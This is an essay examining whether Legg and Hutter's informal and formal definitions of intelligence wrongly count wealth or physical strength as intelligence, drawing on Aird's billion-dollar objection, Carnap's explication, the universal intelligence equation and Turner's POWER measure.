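# Do formal definitions of intelligence lead people to count wealth or physical strength as intelligence?

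## What is the disagreement about?

Intelligence has no standard definition. Psychologists, dictionary writers and computer scientists have proposed dozens. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), the artificial intelligence researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give one of the better known, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is whatever chooses the actions (a person, a dog, a computer program), and the environment is everything the agent acts on and receives perceptions and rewards from. On a plain reading, this definition seems to make a rich person more intelligent than an otherwise identical poor one. People disagree about whether it really does, and about whether that would do any harm.

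Legg and Hutter based their one-sentence definition on other people's definitions. They collected 71, including their own: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They found that intelligence tends to be described as a property of an individual agent dealing with its surroundings, that it is related to success at some goal, and that it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and settings. Their definition combines these features. It doesn't mention learning or understanding because they consider both implicit, since these help an agent succeed in a wide range of settings.

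In a longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence informal definition into a formal measure, an equation that scores an agent by its weighted average success over all computable environments. Much of the disagreement depends on which of the two a person has in mind. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) still takes up the informal definition and welcomes the link it makes between intelligence and performance in decision making, but rejects part of the reasoning behind the equation.

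### The billion-dollar case

Michael Aird raises the objection in *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources* (2020). If somebody gave him a billion dollars, his ability to achieve goals would increase enormously in a great many settings, but the money need not change anything that people would normally call his intelligence.

Aird addresses the obvious reply that money can buy intelligence, or at least some of the things that contribute to it. He could pay for courses, or retire and spend all his time learning. But he could also use the money to get what he wants in ways that don't look like becoming more intelligent, and those uses are enough to support the objection. The gift is a clean test because it can arrive overnight and leave every memory, belief and habit of thought unchanged. If the quantity called intelligence still goes up, it must depend on something besides the mind.

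Aird argues that many capabilities and resources raise an agent's ability to achieve goals, and that the word "intelligence" refers to only some of them. Besides wealth, his examples include physical strength, connections (such as powerful friends), attractiveness and charisma. He grants that strength is useful in fewer situations than intelligence, and that charisma may be partly a matter of intelligence. Intelligence also helps people acquire money and connections, but none of this makes these things identical to intelligence.

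A definition has an unintended inclusion when it covers something that neither its author nor its readers would apply the word to. Aird suspects that many of the 71 definitions have some, perhaps especially those by AI researchers. He quotes Ben Goertzel's "achieving complex goals in complex environments" and Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems", both of which a billion dollars would help with.

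### Why Aird thinks it does little harm

Aird raised the objection but then played it down, using what can be called the low-risk argument. Alex Turner, another participant in the discussion, had replied that the equation ignores how much money an agent has. In his answer, Aird conceded that people already share a fairly good intuitive understanding of what "intelligence" is supposed to mean, so offering them a definition like Legg and Hutter's is no great problem. He wrote that they will not come away believing that intelligence includes wealth and physical strength, and that they would more likely "just not notice that the definitions might imply that". He ended the exchange by saying he did not consider the oversight very important.

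Aird's argument is modest, and he presents it as his own expectation, without evidence about actual readers. He expects readers to keep their old idea of intelligence and not notice where the formal definition departs from it. This would protect them from one mistake, since readers who miss the definition's implication won't start counting wealth as intelligence. But they also can't allow for a difference they haven't noticed, and a second mistake almost depends on that. A writer can establish a conclusion about the ability to achieve goals, state it using the word "intelligence", and pass it to readers who take the word in its ordinary sense. This can happen even if neither the writer nor the readers count wealth as intelligence.

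Michael Aird returned to the point in July 2020 in *Improving the future by influencing actors' benevolence, intelligence, and power*, a post written with Justin Shovelain for the group Convergence Analysis. They offered a way to judge whether making a person or institution more capable helps or harms the long-term future. For this they needed to separate intelligence from power, in which they included non-intellectual abilities and resources that help an actor carry out its plans, such as wealth, political power, persuasiveness and physical force. In a footnote, they write that their use of "intelligence" fits fairly well with most of the definitions Legg and Hutter had collected, including Legg and Hutter's own, but that this last definition, taken literally, would appear to cover wealth and physical strength too.

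These two people cited the definition in support of their usage, noticed that it was too broad, said so in a footnote and carried on. This is roughly what the low-risk argument predicts, but it is weak evidence for that argument, which is about readers who haven't noticed the problem.

In the same post, Aird and Shovelain hold that raising an actor's intelligence is more reliably good than raising its power. A well-meaning organisation with a misguided plan may see its error if it becomes more intelligent, but may just pursue the bad plan faster if it only becomes richer. Suppose a funder accepts this view and applies it using Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence. The funder gives a charity a large grant, and the charity then achieves its goals in twenty countries instead of three. Read literally, the definition implies that the charity has become more intelligent. The funder would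 deny that money is a form of intelligence if asked outright, but still concludes that the charity is now more likely to notice if its plan is a bad one. This does not follow, because the grant may have paid only for trucks.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

The question of whether the definition leads people to count wealth as intelligence can mean any of these:

- The definition implies that wealth and strength count as intelligence.
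- Readers of the definition come to believe that wealth and strength are intelligence.
- Readers reason wrongly because of the definition.

Aird says that formal definitions of intelligence might imply that wealth or physical strength counts as intelligence, but he denies that readers will come to believe this. He doesn't directly discuss whether the definitions could lead readers to reason badly. His lack of concern makes most sense if he assumes that they could do so only by first giving readers that belief. The example of the imaginary funder shows why that assumption is doubtful.

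A definition can also imply that wealth or strength counts as intelligence without misleading anyone. People do not work out everything that follows from the sentences they accept, so nobody may ever draw that conclusion. Or a reader could consistently call every means of success "intelligence" and end up with a peculiar vocabulary but no false conclusions. Readers could also go wrong even if the definition does not have this implication. Suppose Turner is right that the equation leaves money out. Someone who has read only the one-sentence version, and judges intelligence by worldly success because of it, has still made a mistake that the definition contributed to.

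Each claim also needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers can test whether the implication holds by analysing the words and the mathematics. To find out what readers believe, they have to ask them or watch how they sort cases. To show bad reasoning, they need examples from actual arguments, or experiments in which people draw conclusions from a definition that clashes with their own sense of a word. A good result on one claim does not carry over to the others, and the low-risk argument is most persuasive when people don't distinguish between the claims.

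### What kind of definition is it?

Philosophers call the set of things that a word or definition applies to its extension. The extension of "fish", for example, is all fish. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as a quantity, so the dispute is about which differences between two agents belong in its extension. Everyone agrees that differences in memory and reasoning do. Aird argues that a difference in wealth falls within the extension of Legg and Hutter's definition but outside the extension of the word "intelligence".

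Whether such a mismatch is a fault depends on what the definition is for. Some definitions, called lexical definitions, report how a community already uses a term. According to Philosophy Pages, an online reference work, they are more or less correct depending on how accurately they capture that usage. If Legg and Hutter were writing a dictionary entry, the billion-dollar case would refute it, because English speakers do not call people intelligent for being rich. "Wrongly include" would then describe a factual error about English, made first by whoever wrote the entry.

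Someone who stipulates a definition, by contrast, assigns a meaning freely, in the purest case to a brand-new term, so the definition can't misdescribe existing usage. If Legg and Hutter had called their quantity "goal-reach", no one could complain that money adds to it. It is never a mistake to include wealth in a stipulated sense, but it is a mistake to switch back to the old sense halfway through an argument, as the funder did. This is much more tempting when the stipulated meaning is given to a familiar word.

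The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described something in between, called explication, which replaces a vague everyday concept with an exact one fit for scientific use. He used it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) to work out what "probability" should mean. Joseph Chen applies the method to six definitions of intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). As Chen describes it, the new concept should resemble the old one and be exact, fruitful for research and simple. Carnap thought one should ask whether an explication is satisfactory, and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. He did not think it made good sense to ask whether it is right or wrong.

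Carnap's example was "fish". In its older use, the word covered almost anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *Piscis*, that excludes these mammals. This departs from the older use, but it is an improvement because the narrower grouping is more useful in zoology. Carnap allowed considerable differences between the old concept and the new one, but he wanted the new one to be usable in most of the cases where people had used the old. Chen imagines someone defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and very simple, but it is useless because it has almost nothing to do with what anyone meant by the word.

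Legg and Hutter's definition covers what people ordinarily call intelligence and, on Aird's reading, some other things as well. If the definition is an explication, meaning a more precise replacement for the everyday concept, it wrongly includes those things only if they make it less like the everyday concept without making it more useful. Including them could be useful to someone who only wants to know how much an agent could bring about in the world. Aird and Shovelain concede that intelligence and power could be combined as "capability", so far as both help to carry out plans. But combining them hides the difference Aird and Shovelain cared about, between an agent that can see its plan is bad and one that merely has the means to carry it out.

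Explication is also the best description of what Legg and Hutter were doing. They call their sentence an "informal working definition". According to the online text *A General Theory of Intelligence Topics*, an author uses a working definition to prevent misunderstanding and to indicate what a word should mean in spite of current usage. In their survey, Legg and Hutter say it is hard to argue that any one definition is objectively correct, though some are more concise, precise and general than others. This is very close to Carnap's attitude. Holding them to Carnap's standard would not be eccentric, since Pei Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), asks nearly the same things of any definition in the field: that it be similar to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible.

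Legg and Hutter accept that a formal definition of intelligence must describe something people can reasonably call "intelligence". In the longer paper they say this is its most important property, and that producing an equation is not enough without an argument that it has this property. They ask readers to go back over ten expert definitions and check that the formal definition is reasonable. They also criticize other proposals for including things that they shouldn't. If survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, they remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth. When a psychologist defines intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with knowledge possessed, they ask whether a library is therefore intelligent.

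Legg and Hutter do, however, argue that a high score on their equation would be meaningful whether or not one considers it a measure of intelligence, because a machine that achieved it would be impressively powerful and flexible. That sounds more like stipulation, and it could be a starting point for dismissing the billion-dollar case. But when they compare tests and definitions of machine intelligence, they require a valid one to capture intelligence "and not some related quantity", and wealth is clearly a related quantity. The objection that works against definitions that count bacteria and libraries as intelligent is therefore one they have to answer when someone raises it against their own one-sentence definition, although on Carnap's terms a single awkward case would not be enough to reject that definition.

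## Does the one-sentence definition, taken literally, include wealth and strength?

Read as ordinary English, the definition includes both wealth and strength. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then anything that increases this ability increases intelligence, whether or not it affects the mind. Most of the definitions that Legg and Hutter started from were limited to the mind, but they had reasons for dropping this limit when they combined those definitions into one.

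### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter derive the sentence in their longer 2007 paper. They begin with ten definitions of human intelligence that they think take a similar perspective, nine from individual psychologists and one from the American Psychological Association.

Legg and Hutter find the same three features in these ten definitions as in the larger collection: an individual facing its surroundings, success at some goal, and adaptation. They infer from the definitions' emphasis on learning and adaptation that the individual doesn't fully know its environment and will meet situations it could not have anticipated. They conclude that intelligence has to be an ability to deal with a range of possibilities. They call these situations, tasks and problems "environments". Their definition combines an agent, its goals and a wide range of environments.

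Legg and Hutter had already been using nearly the same sentence for two years. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), they wrote of an agent's "general ability" to achieve goals. They had dropped the word "general" by the time of *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). Keeping it would not have excluded wealth, since money helps achieve many kinds of goals.

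A reference to thinking would have excluded wealth and strength, and seven of the ten definitions have one. Dean Simonton defines intelligence as a "set of cognitive capacities" that enable an individual to adapt and thrive, which makes thriving a result of intelligence. The American Psychological Association includes the ability "to overcome obstacles by taking thought", which covers a person who works out how to open a locked door but not one who is strong enough to break it down. Alfred Binet refers to judgement, David Wechsler to rational thinking, R. E. Snow to the demands of cognitive tasks, and W. F. Dearborn and S. S. Colvin to learning.

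The other three have no such restriction. R. Pinter mentions only adapting to new situations, and W. V. Bingham only solving new problems. Robert Sternberg defines what he calls "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain in life, and one of his examples is becoming a very good basketball player, which height and strong legs help with. So Legg and Hutter had a precedent for leaving thought out, but only a minority of the definitions in their own sample did so.

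In explaining their definition, they first write that the important thing is for individuals to be able to "carefully choose their actions" so as to accomplish their goals. A definition based on this remark would have excluded a gift of money, which doesn't make anyone choose more carefully. But their next sentence says that the greater the capacity to succeed at various goals, the greater the intelligence. Choosing well is only one way to succeed, and the finished definition refers to success without requiring careful choice.

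The one-sentence definition loses the emphasis on learning in a similar way. The phrase "wide range of environments" is meant to cover situations that nobody could have foreseen, where an agent would have to learn what to do. But people also save money for such situations, and someone with enough savings can get through a flood or a lost job without learning anything.

### Why they left thought out

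A statement signed by 52 experts called intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter respond, as they do about learning, that these abilities are implicit in their own definition, because an agent that lacked any of them would do worse. They prefer not to list abilities, since it is hard to say which ones an agent will need, and some might be abilities that humans don't have. They therefore treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities rather than as a specific set of them, which makes sense for a definition that has to work for dogs and computer programs as well as people.

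But the same argument makes money implicit in the definition, because an agent without money would also do worse across a wide range of environments. So would an agent without hands. Defining a thing by its effects also includes everything else that produces those effects. For example, if we defined driving skill as the ability to get across town quickly, buying a faster car would make someone a more skilful driver.

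Their other reason is that mental terms need definitions themselves. When the psychologist Lewis Terman defines intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, they object that he must then define abstract thinking. They have the same objection to definitions that mention imagination, creativity or consciousness. Aird considers limiting intelligence to "mental" or "intellectual" abilities, but he also notes that one must then define those terms.

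This is a real drawback for anyone who wants an equation, and in 2006 Legg and Hutter counted the fact that their sentence could be formalised as a point in its favour. But a vague word can still settle the clear cases. People might disagree about whether charisma is a cognitive capacity, but hardly anyone would call a bank balance one. A definition that kept the word "cognitive" would have been less exact but closer to the everyday concept. In Carnap's terms, Legg and Hutter gave up some similarity to get exactness.

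Legg and Hutter are also willing to ignore how an agent gets its results, and call their approach "unabashedly functional". The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter respond that they don't care whether an agent works this way, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems. Someone who takes this view needs a further reason to object when an agent solves its problems by spending money.

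### How many of the 71 definitions have the same gap?

A count of the definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection supports Aird's suspicion about AI researchers. The table shows the definitions with no condition, such as a reference to mind, thinking, learning or knowledge, that would exclude wealth or physical strength.

| Where the definitions come from | Total | No restriction | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
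| Dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups | 18 | 1 | World Book |
| Psychologists | 35 | 6 | Anastasi, Bingham, Gardner, Pinter, Sternberg, Woodrow |
| AI researchers | 18 | 10 | Albus, Fogel, Goertzel, Gudwin, Horst, Legg and Hutter, Masum, Minsky, Newell and Simon, Schank |

That makes 17 of 71, a cautious count because several other entries are hard to place. Arthur Jensen's "general factor that runs through all types of performance" could describe almost anything, and Merriam-Webster lists dealing with "new or trying situations" as an alternative to learning and understanding. The difference between the groups is large however these cases are classified. More than half of the AI researchers' definitions have the gap, compared with about one in six of the psychologists'.

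A likely explanation is that psychologists mostly compare people with other people, and so have to separate intelligence from everything else that makes one person do better than another. Cyril Burt even wanted to rule out a child's "zeal, interest, industry". AI researchers were trying not to tie the word to human minds. Still, a single word can be enough of a restriction. Kevin Warwick, whom Legg and Hutter list with the AI researchers, defines intelligence as "the mental ability to sustain successful life", and without the word "mental" his definition would include wealth.

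An entry in the last column isn't necessarily a mistake by the person quoted. Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" comes from *7.1 Intelligence*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, in which an imaginary critic demands a precise definition and Minsky refuses to give one. He thinks an author should use words the way other people do, and he says that "intelligence" in his book merely means what people usually mean by it, then adds the words that Legg and Hutter quote. He meant those words to point to the everyday concept rather than replace it, so if the two differ on whether a billionaire's wealth counts as intelligence, we should follow the everyday concept.

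J. A. Horst's entry also lacks context, because the collection includes only his definition of "performance intelligence", which is successful performance in a complicated environment. Legg and Hutter's longer paper quotes him more fully, and there he pairs it with "native intelligence", which lies in the information content of the system. Horst could therefore say that a billion dollars improves someone's performance without changing their native intelligence.

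D. Fogel's definition is different again, because it doesn't come in degrees. He calls a system intelligent if it "generates adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments". A rich person and a poor person both qualify, so neither is more intelligent by this definition. Ben Goertzel's definition, which the collection quotes as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", has no similar feature to stop wealth from adding to intelligence.

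### Does "wide range" keep them out?

A defender of the definition could point to its last few words and argue that perhaps money and strength help only in some places and times, while intelligence helps everywhere. Aird considered this as one possible meaning of Turner's reply, but Turner then said he had meant that wealth is part of the environment, not of the agent.

Aird agrees that intelligence is useful in more environments than money is. A billion US dollars would have been useless before about 1700 and will probably be useless after the year 3000. But Legg and Hutter's definition requires only "a wide range" of environments. The money would help anybody, in any job and any country, achieve most of their goals at any time from 1900 to 2020, and Aird thinks that range is wide enough.

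He also shows that judging by breadth of usefulness leaves out things that people usually count as part of intelligence, such as factual knowledge, which the standard Wechsler and Stanford-Binet tests both examine. Knowing when the US presidents were born and died is useful in fewer situations, and for fewer goals, than a billion dollars, so by this criterion money would have a better claim to be intelligence. Legg and Hutter say that being able to deal with a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, which they identify with adapting and learning as quickly as possible. That would justify leaving out the presidents' dates, but it doesn't exclude the money.

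One could also widen the range of environments. In their 2006 paper, Legg and Hutter allow an environment as narrow as tic-tac-toe, where a billion dollars is no use. If most environments were games and puzzles, wealth would matter much less, but it would still matter a little. The definition describes a quantity, and money raises that quantity as long as it helps in some environments and does no harm in the rest. The same goes for strength, which was useful in many centuries when dollars would have been worthless.

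The word "ability" offers a better defence than "wide range" does. In *On General and Non-General Abilities*, Simon Kittle distinguishes two ways in which an ability can be general. First, a person can have it without an opportunity to use it, as a pianist stranded on an island without a piano still has the ability to play. Second, it can apply across a wide range of circumstances. Kittle argues that these are independent of each other. Legg and Hutter's sentence mentions a wide range of circumstances, but a critic of the billion-dollar case needs the distinction between ability and opportunity. The critic could then say that the money gives Aird new opportunities without changing his abilities.

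This is a reasonable way to understand "ability", but not the only one, since people also say that being rich makes someone able to buy a yacht. This reading also doesn't exclude strength, because a weightlifter on the same island is as strong as before, even with nothing to lift.

Others besides Aird read the sentence broadly. An online book chapter, *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* (2011), goes through Legg and Hutter's three features and their definition, then describes a hypothetical in which Bill Gates gives the writer ten billion dollars. The writer could then achieve far more, but doubts that anyone would call this a gain in intelligence. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent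 person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had basically defined intelligence as power.

### Would Legg and Hutter accept the inclusion?

Legg and Hutter's own arguments suggest that they wouldn't count wealth or strength as intelligence. They ask how anyone could check a test of animal intelligence. Psychologists can compare a child's IQ score with later success at school, but animals have no school results, and counting offspring instead would put bacteria at the top. That result looks absurd because bacteria reproduce successfully by dividing quickly, without any thinking. A billionaire who gets what he wants by paying for it also succeeds by means other than thought.

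Legg and Hutter used the library example against V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition. They added the requirement that an agent can use its knowledge effectively for some purpose. This excludes a library, which has no purposes, and would also exclude a heap of banknotes. But Aird's objection is about a person who owns the banknotes and uses them very effectively.

Legg and Hutter also describe a game in which a less intelligent player can do better than an intelligent one. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth round an intelligent player will have noticed this and will keep saying yes, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in that round. Somebody not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive, which Legg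 and Hutter call "dumb luck".

They conclude that an intelligent agent need not succeed in any given situation, as long as it takes the actions one would expect to be most likely to lead to success. This brings back the idea of choosing well, which their definition left out, so they seem to have had a narrower concept in mind than the one they wrote down. By that standard the billion dollars shouldn't count, because it improves what Aird's choices achieve without improving the choices.

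In the exchange with Turner, Aird eventually accepted that the definition works given certain background assumptions about agents and environments, which Legg and Hutter make in their full paper. He objected that they don't mention these assumptions in the collection. There they put the sentence at the end of a list, don't restrict it to machines, and refer readers to other papers for a fuller explanation and the mathematics. About half the entries in the list are by psychologists, most of whom were writing about people. Aird allows that Minsky's, Goertzel's and Horst's phrases could also capture the usual meaning of "intelligence" if one defined some of their terms in the right way. But he finds them "inadequate by themselves" as they stand in the collection, and he points out that Legg and Hutter never warn the reader of this.

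## Does the mathematical definition include them?

The equation leaves out both wealth and strength. It scores only a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and treats the agent's bank balance and muscles as part of the environment. Alex Turner made this point in reply to Aird.

### The parts of the equation

Legg and Hutter define the intelligence of an agent π (pi) as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

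For each computable environment μ (mu), we multiply the total reward V that the agent can expect there by a weight that depends on the environment's complexity, then add up the results.

Mathematically, an agent is just its policy, which gives a probability for each possible next action based on everything the agent has perceived and done so far. The agent could be a computer program or a person pushing buttons on a keyboard.

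The environment likewise takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next perception, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In Legg and Hutter's example, a player guesses each round how many heads will come up when two 50-cent coins are tossed, and wins both coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is either $1 or nothing. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. A more capable policy also keeps count of the results, in case the coins are biased.

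The equation represents goals as rewards. Legg and Hutter didn't want to build a goal into each agent, because the agent would then have only one. They also couldn't explain a goal in words to a dog or a simple program. So the agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Two environments can therefore be physically identical but reward different things, so a wide range of environments also covers a wide range of goals.

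V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, counting from the first turn. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many turns are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to get 0.9 every turn, while another spends 80 turns exploring at an average of 0.2 and then gets 1.0 every turn. The first agent leads by about 90 to 36 after 100 turns but trails by about 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by admitting only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. How much early rewards matter then depends on the environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

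The weights have to differ because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights wouldn't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, but a long random string needs a program about as long as itself. An environment μ has weight 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit, so an environment that needs a 20-bit program counts for about a thousandth as much as one that needs a 10-bit program.

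Another reason Legg and Hutter favour simple environments is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. If an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A polynomial can also give those four numbers and then 58, but we would rate someone who answered 58 lower. Legg and Hutter want agents to benefit, on average, from assuming that the world is simple, so they give simpler environments more weight.

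*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* rejects this part of the reasoning. Hibbard (2008) has a more specific objection in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*. Preferring short programs makes sense when the programs are an agent's answers, but here they are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard admits that giving them less weight is unavoidable as long as infinitely many environments share a finite total, since the weights must then shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

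Legg and Hutter would also dispute that longer programs are always harder problems. They describe a complex environment that is very easy because it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even doing nothing is optimal.

### Where the billion dollars goes

In Turner's terms, having a billion dollars is a fact about the state of the world, so it belongs to the environment, μ. Only the agent's way of choosing actions stays the same across environments.

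Suppose two of the environments in the sum are the same town, except that the agent starts poor in one and rich in the other. Each has a weight of 1/4, which is far too much for anything as complicated as a town but keeps the arithmetic simple. Policy A chooses better than policy B.

| | Expected reward, poor start | Expected reward, rich start | Contribution to Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.325 |
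| Policy B | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.225 |

A rich person following policy B would do better than a poor person following policy A, by 0.7 to 0.4, so someone who judged them by a literal reading of the informal definition would call the rich person more intelligent. But the equation scores both policies from both starts. A contributes 1/4 × 0.4 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.325, and B contributes only 0.225. Giving a fortune to someone who follows B moves them from one column of the table to the next without changing any number in it. A would lead with any other weights too, since it does better from either start.

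Receiving the money halfway through life, as in Aird's example, makes no difference. A policy specifies what an agent would do after every possible history, including histories in which somebody gives it a billion dollars. Aird's policy therefore included what he would do after the gift even before he received it.

The same is true of anything the money buys, even education. If Aird pays for a course, the lessons reach him as observations, and his policy already determined how he would respond to them. His score therefore stays the same even if he comes out better informed and quicker at solving problems. This departs from ordinary speech, since people do say that education can make someone more intelligent. To give him credit for the course, we would have to treat the educated Aird as a new policy and score it from the first turn in every environment. That score would reflect his new knowledge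 but not his money.

The definition does not count physical strength as intelligence, for a similar reason. An action in this framework is only a symbol, such as left, right, up or down in Legg and Hutter's example. If an agent chooses "push", the environment determines whether a door opens. A strong person and a weak person who would always choose the same actions are therefore the same policy in two different environments. Turner added that it makes no sense to call an algorithm physically stronger. That is clearly right for an algorithm, but the boundary between agent and environment is less clear if the agent has a body, tools or limited computing resources.

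Turner suspected that Aird had conflated the ability to achieve goals in general in one fixed environment, which Turner called power or resources, with the ability to get high reward in many environments.

### What the money does increase

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power mathematically and describes it in words as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is very close to Legg and Hutter's sentence about intelligence. Among its examples, money is power because it is useful for many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because most goals become harder to pursue.

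Their definition starts with a single environment, which has a fixed set of states and fixed rules for how actions lead from one state to another. A goal gives each state a reward. To find the power of a state, we draw a goal at random, work out how much reward the best possible policy could collect from there, and average the result over all the goals we might have drawn:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

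Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward the random goal assigns to that state, and V* is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve starting from s. E is the average over goals, and γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards relative to earlier ones. Turner and his co-authors subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

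In a simple case of the definition, an agent chooses one of several outcomes and then stays there. Suppose each goal assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. If the agent can reach only one outcome, that outcome is worth 1/2 on average. If it can reach two, it picks the better one, and the average rises to 2/3. With three it is 3/4, and with n outcomes it is n/(n + 1). So if money lets somebody reach three outcomes instead of one, their power rises from 1/2 to 3/4, but their score on Υ doesn't change.

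| | Legg and Hutter's Υ | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| What gets a score | A policy | A state |
| What varies | The environment, including its rewards and starting point | The goal, within one environment |
| Whose choices count | The agent's own | The best possible |
| Effect of a billion dollars | None | Usually an increase |

The last entry includes the word "usually" because power depends on which goals we average over. If the only goal is to own nothing, for example, a fortune doesn't help. To deal with this, Turner and colleagues take any set of goals and shuffle which states get which rewards. If state A offers every option that state B does and more, then A has more power than B in at least as many shuffles as it has less.

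POWER also leaves out skill. Since it assumes that the agent follows the best possible policy, a fool and a genius in the same position have equal POWER. Turner and his co-authors admit in the appendix that this gives odd results. There is some policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win the lottery. For agents that can't find the best policy, they offer an alternative definition that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

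They illustrate it with an environment that has five final outcomes, two of which are almost impossible to find because only one action out of an astronomical number leads to each. With goals drawn as before, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average, one that has learned to reach the three easy outcomes gets 3/4, and one that can reach all five gets 5/6. The score now depends on the agent's skill as well as its position. One branch has both hard outcomes and one easy one, while the other has two easy ones. An agent that can reach only the easy outcomes gets 1/2 on the first branch and 2/3 on the second, even though the second has fewer options. On the first branch, it is like a person who has a fortune but no idea how to use it.

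This alternative definition is the best mathematical match for Aird's literal reading of Legg and Hutter's sentence, which Υ does not express. It applies to one agent in one world, and the agent can improve its score by choosing better or by getting into a better position. It is also close to what Aird and Shovelain called "capability".

### What a policy can carry with it

Money and muscles belong to the environment, but a policy can contain more than reasoning ability, such as built-in facts, a look-up table of memorised actions, or social skills. Turner allowed that one algorithm might be more charismatic than another, either because somebody had programmed social skills into it or because it would learn them easily where they were useful. So of the things on Aird's list, charisma can raise Υ, at least the part that consists of knowing what to say, but good looks can't.

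Skill with money also counts, since spending and investing are choices. Suppose policy C manages a fortune very well but can barely earn a living. It scores 0.95 from the rich start in the town, more than policy A, but only 0.1 from the poor start. Its contribution is 0.2625, so it ranks between A and B.

Facts about one particular world add very little to the score, however. Suppose a fact takes 20 bits to write down. There are about a million possible strings of that length, so for each world in which the fact holds there are roughly a million others, about equally simple, in which something different is true. An agent that starts out knowing the fact gains an advantage in one of these worlds and has to be ready to drop the assumption in the rest. The US presidents' dates, which Aird compared with a billion dollars, would take hundreds of bits, so knowing them adds almost nothing to the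 score, though still more than having the money, which adds nothing.

Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its expected reward in the chess environment is very high, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. They compare Deep Blue with an agent that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten this agent picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. It would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, so Legg and Hutter rank it higher.

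The definition weights simple environments extremely heavily. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on those with 100 bits or less. A hundred bits is about enough to store a twelve-letter word. So short a program probably couldn't describe a world with banks and dollars, at least on any ordinary machine. The equation would therefore give money very little weight even if money weren't part of the environment.

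The equation leaves out wealth, but it may also be narrower than the everyday concept of intelligence in other respects, since it would give equally little weight to most of what people use their intelligence for. Hibbard notes that a lucky early action in a simple environment may count for more than good choices in a very difficult one. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score very well, because much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human sense organs. They suggest that some machine learning algorithms might not be far behind us, though they say this is difficult to know without experiments.

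### How much depends on the reference machine?

The length of the shortest program depends on the language we write it in, so Kolmogorov complexity is always relative to a reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. Any universal machine can simulate any other if it first reads a translation program. Switching machines therefore adds at most the length of that program to every complexity. A few extra bits hardly matter when we compare very long strings, but ten extra bits can change a weight in Υ by a factor of about a thousand.

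Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they hoped the effect would be minor as long as everyone used simple machines. Hibbard shows how large it can be without that restriction. For any environment, one can build a reference machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces that environment and every other program is useful only if it begins with a long row of zeros. The chosen environment then has half of the maximum possible total weight, and all the others together have almost none. An agent's score is therefore practically half its expected reward in that one environment.

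We could choose a reference machine that favours the rich start in the town. If all other environments together weigh less than 1/64, policy C, which is good only at being rich, scores at least 0.475, and policy A, which does well from either start, scores less than 0.47, so C now ranks above A. Wealth itself still doesn't enter the measure, because the reference machine affects only the weights and not V. No choice of machine can give the same policy one score when its owner is rich and another when he is poor, so Turner's reply to Aird holds on every machine. The choice of machine can change which skills and built-in facts matter, almost without limit.

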